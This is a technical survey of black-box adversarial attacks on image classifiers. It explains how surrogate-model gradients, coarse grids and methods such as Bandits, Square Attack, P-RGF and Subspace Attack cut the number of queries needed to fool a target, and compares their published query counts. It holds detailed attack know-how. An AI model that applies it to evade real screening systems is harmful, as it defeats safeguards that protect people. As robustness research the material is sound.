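# Surrogate models as a way to cut queries in black-box adversarial attacks

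## Why black-box attacks need many queries

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. In an example from *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025), a standard network labels a photograph "goose" with 99.9% confidence, then labels it "park bench" after a faint blocky pattern shifts each pixel value by at most 5% of its range.

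In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the network and can calculate which pixel changes will most impair its performance. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images to the network under attack, called the target model, and read its outputs. Each such exchange is a query. Providers may charge for queries or limit their rate, and a long run of them can raise suspicion. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that a million-query attack would cost about $2,400 at the 2018 prices of one commercial image-screening service. Many researchers have therefore tried to reduce the number of queries by using a surrogate model, a second network that the attacker can inspect fully. How many queries a surrogate can save depends on how many the attack needs without one, which ranges from a few dozen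 per image to a few million.

### What the attacker may change and see

Take an image $x$ with $D$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and correct label $y$. Write $C(x)$ for the target's answer. An adversarial example $x'$ satisfies

$$C(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget and the norm fixes how to measure the size of a change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no single pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. A common setting is 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can spend the budget on a few large changes or spread it thinly. For a 299 by 299 colour image, where $D$ is 268,203, an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 spread evenly moves each value by only about 0.01.

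The condition above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must make the model give one particular wrong answer, which is harder and takes more queries.

The number of queries also depends on what the target returns. A score-based attack uses the scores or probabilities that the target assigns to the classes, while a hard-label attack (often called "decision-based") uses only the top label. In the targeted tests of Ilyas and colleagues, the median attack took 11,550 queries when the target returned all its probabilities, 49,624 when it returned only the top class with its probability, and 2.7 million when it returned only the label. With labels alone, they had to estimate a score by randomly perturbing the image and measuring how often the target still returned the wanted label, so each measurement of progress took many queries.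 Hard-label attacks have improved a great deal since then, but *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still reports that they need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for strong score-based attacks.

The target may also have a defence such as adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples against the network while it is still learning and trains it to label them correctly. The resulting robust model seldom changes its answer in response to small perturbations, but it is less accurate on ordinary images. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) attacked a standard ResNet-50 that classifies 76.1% of clean test images correctly and a robust version that classifies 54.5% correctly. Against robust targets, attacks mostly fail more often instead of just taking longer.

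### Estimating a gradient from queries

The white-box attack that most black-box attacks imitate is projected gradient ascent (the literature usually says PGD, for projected gradient descent). Let $f(x, y)$ be a loss that grows as the target becomes less sure of the correct label. Its gradient $\nabla f$ is a list of $D$ numbers giving the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The attacker repeats

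$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\,(x_t + \eta\, g_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient scaled to unit length (for $\ell_2$) or reduced to its signs (for $\ell_\infty$), $\eta$ is a step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the budget. Often a few steps are enough.

A black-box attacker has no gradient to put into this formula but can estimate one from scores. The obvious way is to nudge each pixel value in turn and see what happens to the loss. If $f_i^{+}$ and $f_i^{-}$ are the losses after raising and lowering pixel value $i$ by a small constant $\sigma$, the gradient's entry for that pixel value is about

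$$\frac{f_i^{+} - f_i^{-}}{2\sigma} .$$ *ZOO* (2017), by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues, built an early attack on such coordinate-wise differences. Even the cheaper one-sided version needs one query per pixel value plus one for the unmodified image. As Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, point out, that comes to 268,204 queries for a single gradient of Inception v3, a standard classifier for ImageNet, the benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. *ZOO* itself cut the bill by searching over a coarser image and by sampling the more important pixels first.

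The random gradient-free (RGF) estimator gives up on individual pixels. It draws $q$ random directions $u_i$ across the whole image, measures the slope of the loss along each, and adds up the directions weighted by their slopes:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(x+\sigma u_i, y) - f(x,y)}{\sigma}\, u_i .$$

Natural evolution strategies (NES), a variant that Ilyas and colleagues applied to black-box attacks, draws the directions from a Gaussian distribution. It queries the model at opposite pairs of points, $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$, which makes the estimate less noisy.

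The attacker can now choose $q$ freely, but $D$ has not gone away. A random direction in a space of $D$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, the gradient included, so each query recovers only a sliver of it. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, derived the expected error of the RGF estimator for any way of sampling unit-length directions. When all directions are equally likely, their formula simplifies. The share of the squared gradient that the estimate captures is

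$$\frac{q}{D + q - 1}.$$

With 50 queries on a 299 by 299 image, an estimate built from random directions captures about 0.0002 of the squared gradient. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is then roughly 0.014, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Reaching a cosine of 0.1 takes about 2,700 queries. Capturing half of the squared gradient takes about 268,000, so at high accuracy random directions save almost no queries over going pixel by pixel.

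These attacks can succeed even with inaccurate gradient estimates. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry gave a one-step $\ell_\infty$ attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. It still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. NES can therefore work with thousands of queries, whereas estimating the full gradient would take hundreds of thousands.

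### Bandits and Square Attack

"Prior Convictions" proves that NES produces nearly the same estimate as least squares, and that no method does better when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Better sampling alone can therefore save few queries. To save more, the attacker needs a prior, meaning information held before querying about which search directions are more promising.

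"Prior Convictions: Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Bandits and Priors" identifies two priors that require no second model. First, the gradient changes little between steps of an attack, with successive gradients having a cosine of about 0.9. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, so the attacker can use one value per square tile of $k$ by $k$ pixels, which divides the number of unknowns by $k^2$. The paper's attack, Bandits, keeps an estimate of the gradient on this coarse grid and carries it from round to round. In each round, it draws a random direction and uses two queries to test the estimate shifted slightly towards that direction and slightly away from it. It then updates the estimate according to which version raised the loss more, and moves the image a step along the updated estimate. On Inception v3, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and a limit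 of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images and averaged 1,735 queries on the rest, while Bandits failed on 4.6% and averaged 1,117.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use gradients. The $\ell_\infty$ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel shifted up or down by the full perturbation budget. It then picks a square at random and moves every value in it to the top or bottom of its allowed range, choosing the direction at random for each colour channel. The attack queries the target once and keeps the square if the target's margin in favour of the correct class has shrunk. Otherwise, it discards the square and tries another. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule.

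The square shape of the patches in Square Attack matters because convolutional networks scan an image with small square filters, and a square patch fills more filter positions completely than any other shape of the same area. Scattering the same number of changed pixels, with independent signs, raised the average on a ResNet-50 from 73 queries to 401. In the main comparison, Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, and failed on at most 0.3% of images. Bandits averaged 957, 727 and 394 on the same networks. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so its opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

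### How papers count queries

All of these averages cover only successful attacks. This is the usual convention, but it can be badly misleading, because when an attack fails on a hard image, the queries it used there are left out of the average.

Suppose two attacks are run on the same ten images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on six easy images with 200 queries each and fails on the four hard ones. Attack B does better on every image, succeeding on the easy ones with 100 queries each and on the hard ones with 3,000 each.

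| Way of counting | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over each attack's own successes | 200 | 1,260 |
| Median over each attack's own successes | 200 | 100 |
| Mean over images that both solved | 200 | 100 |
| Mean with failures charged at the limit | 4,120 | 1,260 |

In the first row, A appears to need only a sixth as many queries. Counting each failure as having used the full query limit corrects the ranking, but the size of the gap then depends on the limit. With a limit of 100,000 queries, A's mean would be 40,120. The median is more stable, but it barely reflects the hard images, which take most of the queries.

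Published results show the same reversal. A version of Bandits that only reuses past gradients looked slightly worse than NES, averaging 1,781 queries against 1,735, but it averaged 1,214 on the images that NES could solve. Square Attack under the $\ell_2$ norm averaged 1,100 queries on Inception v3, while SimBA, a simpler random search that adds or subtracts one fixed direction at a time, averaged 651. But SimBA had failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. When Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only the images that every attack in the comparison had solved, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA averaged 647.

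Unequal access to information also distorts comparisons between attacks. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found new methods beating older ones that had less information. In one case, they gave the older attack surrogate models as well, and the published ranking reversed. Query counts also leave out the computing needed to train a surrogate, which is considerable for ImageNet-sized models.

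*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) provides the best recent benchmark for attacks without surrogates. Its attack, RIBA, trains a tiny network on the answers to past queries and uses it to choose the next perturbation. On Inception v3, RIBA averaged 239 queries (median 66), against 221 (median 31) for Square Attack. On ViT-B/16, a transformer that is not built around the convolutional filters that squares exploit, RIBA averaged 311 (median 79) and Square Attack 204 (median 102). Success rates were above 99% throughout, so the choice of convention hardly matters here. Square Attack, which dates from 2019, is still about as good as anything in this setting, so a surrogate that saves many queries compared with NES may save very few compared with Square Attack.

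Targeted attacks leave more room to cut queries. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* reports that targeted NES attacks on Inception v3 averaged 10,164 queries over successful runs and 10,452 over all runs, even when searching on a coarse grid.

### Transfer without queries

A transfer attack uses no queries to construct the adversarial image. The attacker runs projected gradient ascent on a surrogate model and submits only the finished image to the target. This can work because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another that does the same task, even when the two have quite different designs.

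How often transfer works depends on how many of the same perturbations harm both models, and the models' designs are a poor guide to that. Zheng and colleagues tried all 144 pairings of twelve networks from four families. Transfer was generally good within a family but erratic across families. For example, perturbations transferred readily between ConvNeXt, a convolutional family, and Swin, a transformer family, although the two process images by different mechanisms. The strongest combination of transfer methods in their untargeted tests succeeded 78.5% of the time on average, and targeted transfer is harder.

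The failures have a simple geometry. Let $v$ be the transfer gradient, the surrogate's gradient scaled to unit length, and let $\alpha$ be its alignment, the cosine of the angle between $v$ and the target's true gradient. A small step of length $\eta$ along $v$ changes the target's loss by about

$$\eta\,\alpha\,\|\nabla f(x)\| .$$

If $\alpha$ is zero or negative for an image, the step does nothing or raises the target's confidence in the correct answer. Taking more steps does not fix this, because each one is chosen to increase the surrogate's loss and the attacker never sees the target's. Cheng and colleagues attribute the still unsatisfactory success rates of transfer attacks to this lack of an adjustment procedure.

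Query-based attacks get plenty of feedback but start with almost no information about which direction to search. By the formula for random directions, a surrogate with an alignment of just 0.1 already gives a direction as good as an estimate built from about 2,700 queries. An attacker could benefit from both the surrogate and the feedback by starting from the surrogate's direction and using queries to correct it.

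## Biasing gradient estimates towards a surrogate's gradient

An attacker can use a surrogate with little change to the random gradient-free (RGF) estimator by drawing more of the search directions near the transfer gradient $v$. Each query then recovers more of the target's gradient if $v$ points roughly the same way, but is wasted if it does not. It is hard to choose how strongly to bias the search towards $v$ because the attacker doesn't know its alignment $\alpha$ with the target's gradient.

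A surrogate's gradient tends to align only weakly with the target's. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), the gradients of different ImageNet classifiers were almost orthogonal, with cosines close to 0 for most images. But a random direction in 268,203 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.002 with the target's gradient. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 would still be almost orthogonal to the target's, but about 26 times better aligned with it than a random direction.

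### Stretching the search distribution

Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2019), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, worked out the trade-off for optimisation in general. Their method, Guided ES, minimises a function of $n$ variables when the only gradients available are biased or corrupted ones. It stores the last $k$ of these surrogate gradients, and the space they span is the guiding subspace. It then draws Gaussian search directions whose covariance, up to an overall scale, is

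$$\Sigma = \frac{w}{n}\, I + \frac{1-w}{k}\, U U^{\top},$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the guiding subspace. The weight $w$ runs from 0 to 1. At $w = 1$ the cloud of search directions is round, as in NES, and at $w = 0$ it lies entirely within the guiding subspace. In between, it is an ellipsoid stretched along the surrogate gradients. Each direction costs a pair of queries at opposite points, and the method multiplies the resulting estimate by a scale factor $\beta$.

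Let $\rho$ be the fraction of the gradient's length that lies in the guiding subspace. With a single surrogate gradient, $\rho$ is just the size of $\alpha$. Write $a = w/n$ for the variance of the search along each direction outside the subspace, and $b = w/n + (1-w)/k$ for the variance along each direction inside it. For one pair of queries, the expected squared error of the estimate, relative to the squared gradient, is the sum of two terms:

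$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-\beta a)^2(1-\rho^2) + (1-\beta b)^2\rho^2$$

$$\text{variance} = \beta^2\left[(a+a^2)(1-\rho^2) + (b+b^2)\rho^2\right]$$

At one extreme, $w = 1$ and $\beta = n$, the estimate is unbiased, but its variance is $n+1$ times the squared gradient. At the other, $w = 0$ and $\beta = k$, the variance drops to $(k+1)\rho^2$, but the estimate misses any part of the gradient outside the guiding subspace.

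Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this bias "safe". The average estimate is $\beta\Sigma\nabla f$, and multiplying by $\Sigma$ never turns a vector by more than 90 degrees. A bad surrogate can therefore slow the search, but it cannot make the average estimate point against the true gradient.

Minimising the total error over $w$ and $\beta$ gives a nearly all-or-nothing rule:

- If $\rho < \sqrt{k/n}$, the best choice is $w = 1$, which ignores the surrogate gradients.
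- If $\rho > \sqrt{(k+4)/(n+4)}$, the best choice is $w = 0$, which searches only the guiding subspace.
- Mixing pays only between these two values.

The lower threshold is about what a randomly chosen subspace of the same size would score, so the rule discards surrogate gradients exactly when they are no better than random ones. The thresholds are 0.17 and 0.26 for $k = 3$ and $n = 100$, and 0.0019 and 0.0043 for one transfer gradient on a 299 by 299 colour image. Because the two thresholds are so close, Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that simply switching between the surrogate gradient and random search would probably work too.

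Applying the rule requires knowing $\rho$, which is usually unknown. The paper uses $w = \tfrac12$ and $\beta = 2$ in all its experiments and leaves estimating $\rho$ during the search to future work. These fixed values worked well enough on random quadratic functions with a deliberately biased gradient. Guided ES descended quickly at first by following the biased gradient, then effectively switched to random search once that gradient yielded little further improvement. Ordinary evolution strategies converged more slowly.

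### How P-RGF sets the weight

Cheng and colleagues independently arrived at a similar idea and applied it to black-box attacks. Their prior-guided random gradient-free method (P-RGF) estimates the alignment during the attack and uses it to calculate the best weight.

They begin by defining how bad a gradient estimate $\hat g$ is. Its loss, $L(\hat g)$, is the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the estimate, after multiplying the estimate by whichever non-negative constant makes that figure smallest. The rescaling is there because projected gradient ascent normalises the gradient anyway, so only its direction matters. Suppose that the attacker draws $q$ unit-length directions $u_i$ independently from some distribution, and let $C = \mathbb{E}[u_i u_i^{\top}]$ describe how that distribution spreads over the space. For a vanishingly small query step $\sigma$, the loss is

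$$L(\hat g) = \|\nabla f\|^2 - \frac{(\nabla f^{\top} C\, \nabla f)^2}{\left(1-\frac1q\right)\nabla f^{\top} C^2\, \nabla f + \frac1q\, \nabla f^{\top} C\, \nabla f} .$$

The subtracted fraction divided by $\|\nabla f\|^2$ is the share of the squared gradient norm that the estimate captures, which is roughly the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient. Setting $C = I/D$ gives the earlier formula for purely random directions.

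The attacker knows of one promising direction and has no reason to prefer any of the others. P-RGF therefore gives weight $\lambda$ to $v$ and spreads the rest evenly, by drawing

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\; v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $v$. Setting $\lambda = 1/D$ recovers ordinary RGF. The value that minimises the loss has a closed form:

$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{D+2q-2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\left(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\right)}{2\alpha^2 Dq - \alpha^4 D(D+2q-2) - 1} & \text{in between} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{D+2q-2} \end{cases}$$

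The best weight $\lambda^*$ rises with $\alpha$. If the surrogate is better than a random direction, the weight falls as $q$ grows, since an attacker who can make many queries needs the surrogate less. When $\lambda^* = 1$, P-RGF steps along $v$ without drawing any search directions, which saves the $q$ queries they would have required.

The formula needs $\alpha = v^{\top}\nabla f / \|\nabla f\|$. One query a short distance along $v$ gives the numerator. For the denominator, the attacker measures the slopes $s_1, \dots, s_S$ along $S$ random directions. A squared slope along a random direction averages $\|\nabla f\|^2/D$, so

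$$\|\nabla f\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{D}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} s_i^2}\; .$$

Estimating one number this way takes far fewer queries than estimating a direction. P-RGF uses $S = 10$, for which the usual sampling error is about 22%, and repeats the measurement only every ten steps because the gradient's length changes slowly. If the estimated $\alpha$ is negative, the attacker flips the sign of $v$, which a pure transfer attack cannot do.

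P-RGF can also use the coarse grid from Bandits. The attacker draws the random part of each direction on a grid of 50 by 50 squares with three colour channels, enlarges it to the full image and removes any component along $v$. This cuts the space of random directions from 268,203 dimensions to 7,500. A second version of $\lambda^*$ accounts for how much of the gradient the coarse grid can express, which the attacker estimates by measuring slopes along a few more random directions.

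### What the weighting gains

With $D = 268{,}203$ and $q = 50$, P-RGF ignores the transfer gradient below an alignment of about 0.002, uses it alone above about 0.019, and mixes it with random directions in between. Guided ES mixes the two over a much narrower range because its analysis assumes a single pair of queries. With 50 queries, random directions help over a wider range.

At $\alpha = 0.01$, in the middle of the band, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.013. Even this small value gives every search direction a component of 0.11 along $v$, about 60 times what a random direction would have. The estimate then captures about 0.00021 of the squared gradient norm, compared with 0.00019 for purely random directions and 0.00010 for $v$ alone.

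This gain is small, and a poor choice of $\lambda$ eliminates it. By the same formula, $\lambda = 0.05$ captures 0.00018, slightly less than ignoring the surrogate. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the estimate captures 0.000105, so the attacker uses 50 queries to get what is practically $v$ itself. Even with the ideal weight, the formula implies that mixing captures at most about a third more than the better of the two pure strategies. Much of P-RGF's reduction in queries probably comes from the steps where $\lambda^* = 1$, which need almost no queries.

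Mixing helps so little because each query measures the slope along a blend of $v$ and $r_i$. If the loss rises because of $v$, the estimator still adds the whole blend to its total, including an $r_i$ that did not contribute to the rise.

Keeping the two apart avoids this. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues describe a variant called gradient averaging, which Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior*, later presented on an equal footing with biased sampling. The attacker computes an ordinary RGF estimate from random directions, scales it to unit length, and takes a weighted average with $v$:

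$$\hat g = \mu\, v + (1-\mu)\,\frac{\hat g_{\text{RGF}}}{\|\hat g_{\text{RGF}}\|}, \qquad \mu^* \approx \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + c}, \qquad c \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{D+q-1}} .$$

Here $c$ is the expected cosine between the RGF estimate and the true gradient, about 0.014 for 50 queries. The RGF estimate and the surrogate's gradient are nearly perpendicular, so the shares of the true gradient they capture add up to $\alpha^2 + c^2$. At $\alpha = 0.01$ that is 0.00029, a third more than biased sampling achieves. The exact weights in the average matter little, since an equal mixture would still capture 0.00028.

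The variant also stops using random directions at a lower alignment. When $\mu^*$ reaches about 0.41, it uses $v$ alone, on the grounds that the extra accuracy from random directions is not worth $q$ queries. For $q = 50$, this happens at an alignment of just under 0.01, half of P-RGF's threshold.

### Measuring the surrogate's direction separately

A cleaner solution does not need $\alpha$ at all. Meier, Mujika and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Gradient Estimation in Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent Directions*, spend one measurement on the slope along $v$ itself. The remaining $q-1$ go to random unit directions $u_i$ that are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another. The estimate is

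$$\hat g = (v^{\top}\nabla f)\, v + \sum_{i=1}^{q-1} (u_i^{\top}\nabla f)\, u_i .$$

This sum is the projection of the true gradient onto the space spanned by the measured directions. No other vector in that space has a higher cosine with the gradient, and the measurements contain no information about anything outside it, so this is the best use of the $q$ slopes. If $v$ is useless, its slope is near zero and it adds almost nothing to the sum, so no weight has to be set.

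The expected accuracy takes two lines to derive. The measured directions are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the estimate's squared cosine is the sum of the squared cosines of the individual directions. The transfer gradient contributes $\alpha^2$. The remaining $1-\alpha^2$ of the squared gradient lies in the $D-1$ dimensions perpendicular to $v$, and by symmetry each random direction picks up on average an equal share of it. So

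$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{q-1}{D-1} .$$

The table shows this for $q = 50$, in millionths of the squared gradient. Purely random directions would capture 186 in every row.

| Alignment α | Transfer gradient alone | P-RGF with λ* | Projection | Random queries the prior is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25 | 191 | 208 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 213 | 283 | 27 |
| 0.015 | 225 | 265 | 408 | 60 |
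| 0.02 | 400 | 400 (no random queries) | 583 | 107 |
| 0.05 | 2,500 | 2,500 (no random queries) | 2,682 | 670 |

The last column is a useful rule of thumb. Each random direction captures about $1/D$ of the squared gradient and $v$ captures $\alpha^2$, so measuring the slope along $v$ is worth about $\alpha^2 D$ random queries. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore quadruples the value of $v$. The break-even point is $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.0019, where $v$ is worth the one query it uses.

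The rule applies to a single gradient estimate and does not directly give the number of queries a whole attack needs. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the projection captures 14 times as much of the squared gradient as 50 random directions do, so its cosine with the gradient is about 3.8 times as large. A step of fixed length raises the loss in proportion to this cosine, so an attack would need roughly a quarter as many steps if $\alpha$ stayed at 0.05 throughout.

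An attacker with several surrogates can make their gradients perpendicular to one another and measure the slope along each. A second surrogate then contributes only the part of its gradient that is perpendicular to the first's. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) extends the analysis to several surrogates for targets that return only labels, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds an accelerated search.

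All these formulas assume that the loss is linear over the distance $\sigma$ between the queried points and that the scores contain no noise. A smaller $\sigma$ makes the linear approximation more accurate but shrinks the difference that the attacker has to detect. P-RGF's experiments use $\sigma = 0.0001\sqrt{D}$, which moves each pixel value by about 0.0001. A query along a random direction then typically changes the loss by only 0.0001 times the length of the gradient. Along a transfer gradient $v$ with an alignment of 0.05, the change is 26 times as large. It would therefore take much less noise or rounding in the scores to hide the change along a random direction than the change along $v$.

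### Savings on ImageNet

Cheng and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, using 50 queries per gradient estimate and at most 10,000 queries per image. The attacks were untargeted, with a generous $\ell_2$ budget of $\sqrt{0.001 D}$. For a 299 by 299 image this is about 16, equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.03. The table gives mean queries over successful attacks. All success rates were between 96.5% and 100%, so leaving out the failures distorts the means little.

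| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF (no surrogate) | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| P-RGF, λ fixed at 0.5 | 1,119 | 710 | 635 |
| P-RGF, λ fixed at 0.05 | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
| P-RGF with λ* | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Gradient averaging, μ fixed at 0.5 | 958 | 528 | 485 |
| Gradient averaging with μ* | 735 | 320 | 250 |
| RGF on the coarse grid | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| P-RGF with λ* on the coarse grid | 649 | 250 | 232 |

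With the calculated weight, the surrogate cut queries by 43% on Inception v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50. As expected, the reduction was largest on ResNet-50, the target most like the surrogate, but it was nearly as large on VGG-16, which is not a residual network. These averages are for the paper's own settings, which a later re-run changed.

The results with fixed weights agree with the theory. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 saved only 5% to 15% of queries, and on Inception v3 it also lowered the success rate from 97.7% to 96.5%. Gradient averaging with a fixed half-and-half mixture did much better, as expected from its tolerance of wrong weights. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.05 also beat plain RGF. In theory, it should not do so when the alignment is 0.01 or below, so the alignment must often have been higher.

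On Inception v3, the average cosine between the transfer gradient and the true gradient fell as the attack went on, and $\lambda^*$ fell with it. The surrogate helped most in the opening steps and steadily less after that, while the combined estimate kept a higher cosine with the true gradient. This is evidence against using any fixed weight. It also means that hard images, which need many steps, benefit less from the surrogate than their opening steps would suggest.

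A surrogate helps less when RGF already draws its random directions on a coarse grid, where adding the surrogate saves 29%, 33% and 46% of queries on the three networks. If the grid has $d$ dimensions and contains a share $A^2$ of the squared gradient, each random query captures about $A^2/d$, and the transfer gradient is worth $\alpha^2 d/A^2$ random queries, compared with $\alpha^2 D$ without the grid. Even if the 7,500-dimensional grid contained only a tenth of the squared gradient, a surrogate with an alignment of 0.05 would be worth about 190 queries per estimate, down from 670.

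Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm with a budget of 0.05, P-RGF cut the mean number of queries from 1,565 to 979 on Inception v3 and from 990 to 507 on ResNet-50. On the coarse grid, it averaged 812 on Inception v3, 370 on VGG-16 and 388 on ResNet-50. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, averaged between about a quarter and a twelfth of these counts on the same three networks. The two papers used different samples of images, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. The surrogate greatly reduced the queries needed for gradient estimation, but P-RGF still needed more than Square Attack on undefended classifiers.

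### Convergence and past gradients as priors

A better gradient estimate at each step should mean fewer steps, and Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, proved how many fewer. They analyse minimisation, which is the attacker's problem with the sign of the loss reversed. Each step moves along the estimated direction by an amount proportional to the slope measured there. Suppose that the function is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. If the expected squared cosine of every estimate is at least $m$, then after $T$ steps the expected gap to the minimum satisfies

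$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \le \frac{2L'R^2}{m\,(T+1)} ,$$

where $L'$ depends on $L$ and the step size, and $R$ measures how far from the minimum the search can stray. Doubling the squared cosine halves the number of steps needed for the same guarantee.

For $q$ random directions, $m$ is $q/D$. Adding a prior to these directions through the projection estimator never lowers $m$, so the guarantee is at least as good as without the prior, however bad the prior is. This takes one extra query per step. A classifier's loss is not convex in the pixels, so the theorem does not strictly cover attacks. But the bound on progress in a single step, which links a better estimate to a better step, needs only smoothness.

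Meier and colleagues proposed using the previous step's gradient estimate, which is already available, as the prior instead of a surrogate's gradient. If the gradient never changed, the estimate would improve with each step, reaching a squared cosine of one half with the true gradient after about $D$ queries, only twice as many as a single optimal estimate would need. Real gradients do change, but reusing the last estimate still helped when training a digit classifier with 1.8 million parameters by plain gradient descent. It cut the steps needed to reach a set loss from 727 to 295, with essentially the same work per step.

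The 2021 analysis calls this method History-PRGF and shows when it helps. Let $s$ be the step size as a fraction of the theoretical best, $1/L$. Then the squared cosine between the old estimate and the new gradient is at least $(1-s)^2$ times the squared cosine between the old estimate and the old gradient. This factor is 0.81 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.25 at $s = 0.5$. At $s = 1$ the guarantee vanishes, because a well-judged step leaves no slope in that direction. Past gradients therefore make up for steps that are too small, which are common in practice because $L$ is unknown.

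Cheng and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks on 500 images of handwritten digits. Halving the step size raised the median number of queries from 777 to 1,596 for RGF, but only from 484 to 572 for History-PRGF. Halving it again raised History-PRGF's median to 704. They also tried adding a form of momentum, which made the method faster on artificial test functions but made almost no difference to the attacks.

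A surrogate's gradient should be more useful than the attacker's past gradient estimates. If successive gradients have a cosine of 0.9, as in *Prior Convictions*, and differ in a random direction, as Meier and colleagues assume for simplicity, the projection estimator with 50 queries per step would settle at about five times the squared cosine that random directions alone achieve. The old estimate would then have an alignment of about 0.028 with the new gradient and be as useful as around 210 random queries per step. A surrogate with a lower alignment would contribute less than the old estimate, though the projection estimator can use both at once.

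Past gradients have done worse in practice than this calculation suggests. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues in 2019, the version of Bandits that reuses past gradients without a coarse grid averaged 1,560 queries on Inception v3, compared with 1,309 for plain RGF. Bandits updates its stored gradient by a different rule from the projection estimator, so this is not a direct test of the calculation.

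A single noisy measurement can also erase the direction built up over earlier steps. When Meier and colleagues scrambled the measured values in 20% of the updates, training with one past direction did much worse. Keeping the last four directions solved this, because a good direction is then lost only after four bad measurements in a row. A transfer gradient avoids the problem because the attacker recomputes it from the surrogate at every step.

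## Searching only along directions the surrogate supplies

P-RGF still spends many of its queries on random directions. An attacker can leave these out and search only a small subspace supplied by surrogates. As with the coarse grid, if the subspace has $d$ dimensions and contains a share $A^2$ of the squared gradient, a direction drawn uniformly from it captures $A^2/d$ on average. This beats a random direction from the full space, which captures $1/D$, whenever $A^2 > d/D$. However, no number of queries can recover the part of the gradient outside the subspace, and the attack cannot make progress if no direction inside it raises the target's loss.

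### Subspace Attack

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, first tested whether an attack can succeed without searching most directions. Their target was a wide residual network that sorts CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 colour images into ten classes, so $D$ is 3,072. For each of 1,000 images, they drew $m$ random perpendicular directions and restricted Bandits to the space those directions spanned, with a limit of 2,000 queries. Raising $m$ above about 500 barely changed the failure rate or the query counts. With 2,000 directions, about 10% of attacks failed, roughly the same as when searching the whole space.

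An attack can therefore succeed in far fewer than $D$ dimensions, but discarding dimensions at random saves no queries. A random subspace of $d$ dimensions contains on average $d/D$ of the squared gradient norm, so a random direction within it still captures only $1/D$ on average. Query counts in the experiment stayed high. To find better directions, Yan and colleagues took the loss gradients of nine other CIFAR-10 networks and added them to the subspace one at a time. These gradients captured more of the target's gradient than the same number of random directions, and attacks confined to them failed less often.

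Subspace Attack keeps the Bandits procedure but replaces its random directions with gradients from these "reference models". In each round, the attacker picks one reference model at random, computes its loss gradient at the current image and uses the usual two queries to test the running estimate along that gradient. Using one model per round reduces computation and takes almost no extra queries, averaging 392 against 389 for searching the whole span of five gradients in every round.

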